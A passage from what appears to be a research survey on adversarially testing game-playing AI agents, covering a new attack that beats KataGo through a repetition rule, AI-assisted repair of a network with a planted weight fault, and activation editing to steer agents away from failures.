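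The gift attack is harder to classify. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The attack doesn't involve a ring, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as qualitatively new.

This adversary may have found an old weakness that earlier searches overlooked, because Tseng and colleagues started it from an early stage of the original adversary's training to encourage it to explore. Playing it against a version of KataGo from before the defence would help to show whether the weakness is old. If the earlier version wins consistently at the same number of visits, the weakness appeared later, but either the defence or KataGo's ordinary training, which continued during that time, could be responsible.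 To separate the two causes, KataGo's developer would have to train a copy for equally long without the ring positions.

### Neural networks with edited weights

Cascioli and colleagues directly edited their agents' leaf values, which are parameters, and then searched the agents again. There is much less evidence about edited neural networks. The two closest works cover how to make and check such edits, but not adversarial search for what the edits broke.

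*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) gives an AI model a game-playing network with a planted fault and asks it to correct the weights. The fault changes two weights by moving one hidden unit's contribution from one action to another. The model repaired the network in 4 of 18 attempts, each time by changing a single weight, which produced an optimal policy different from the original. When the instructions no longer said that the fault was in "one output", the model typically changed two weights, and one of its two successful repairs was the correction the fault required.

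The paper scores each repair by how well the resulting network plays. Two policies can have the same score and still choose different actions in some states, and these differences may matter if the opponent changes. A paired search against other opponents could show whether a repair with a perfect score has broken anything.

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a procedure that also edits activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes from each observation. It first collects failures through destructive tests, then locates their source with probes, which are simple models that read information from the activations. Small changes to the activations then steer the agent away from the failure, and further training makes the new behaviour permanent. Finally, the procedure checks that the agent's older abilities have not got worse.

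An activation edit is easy to switch on and off before the further training, so testers could use differential adaptive stress testing to compare the same network with and without the edit. This might reveal failures that the final check doesn't cover.
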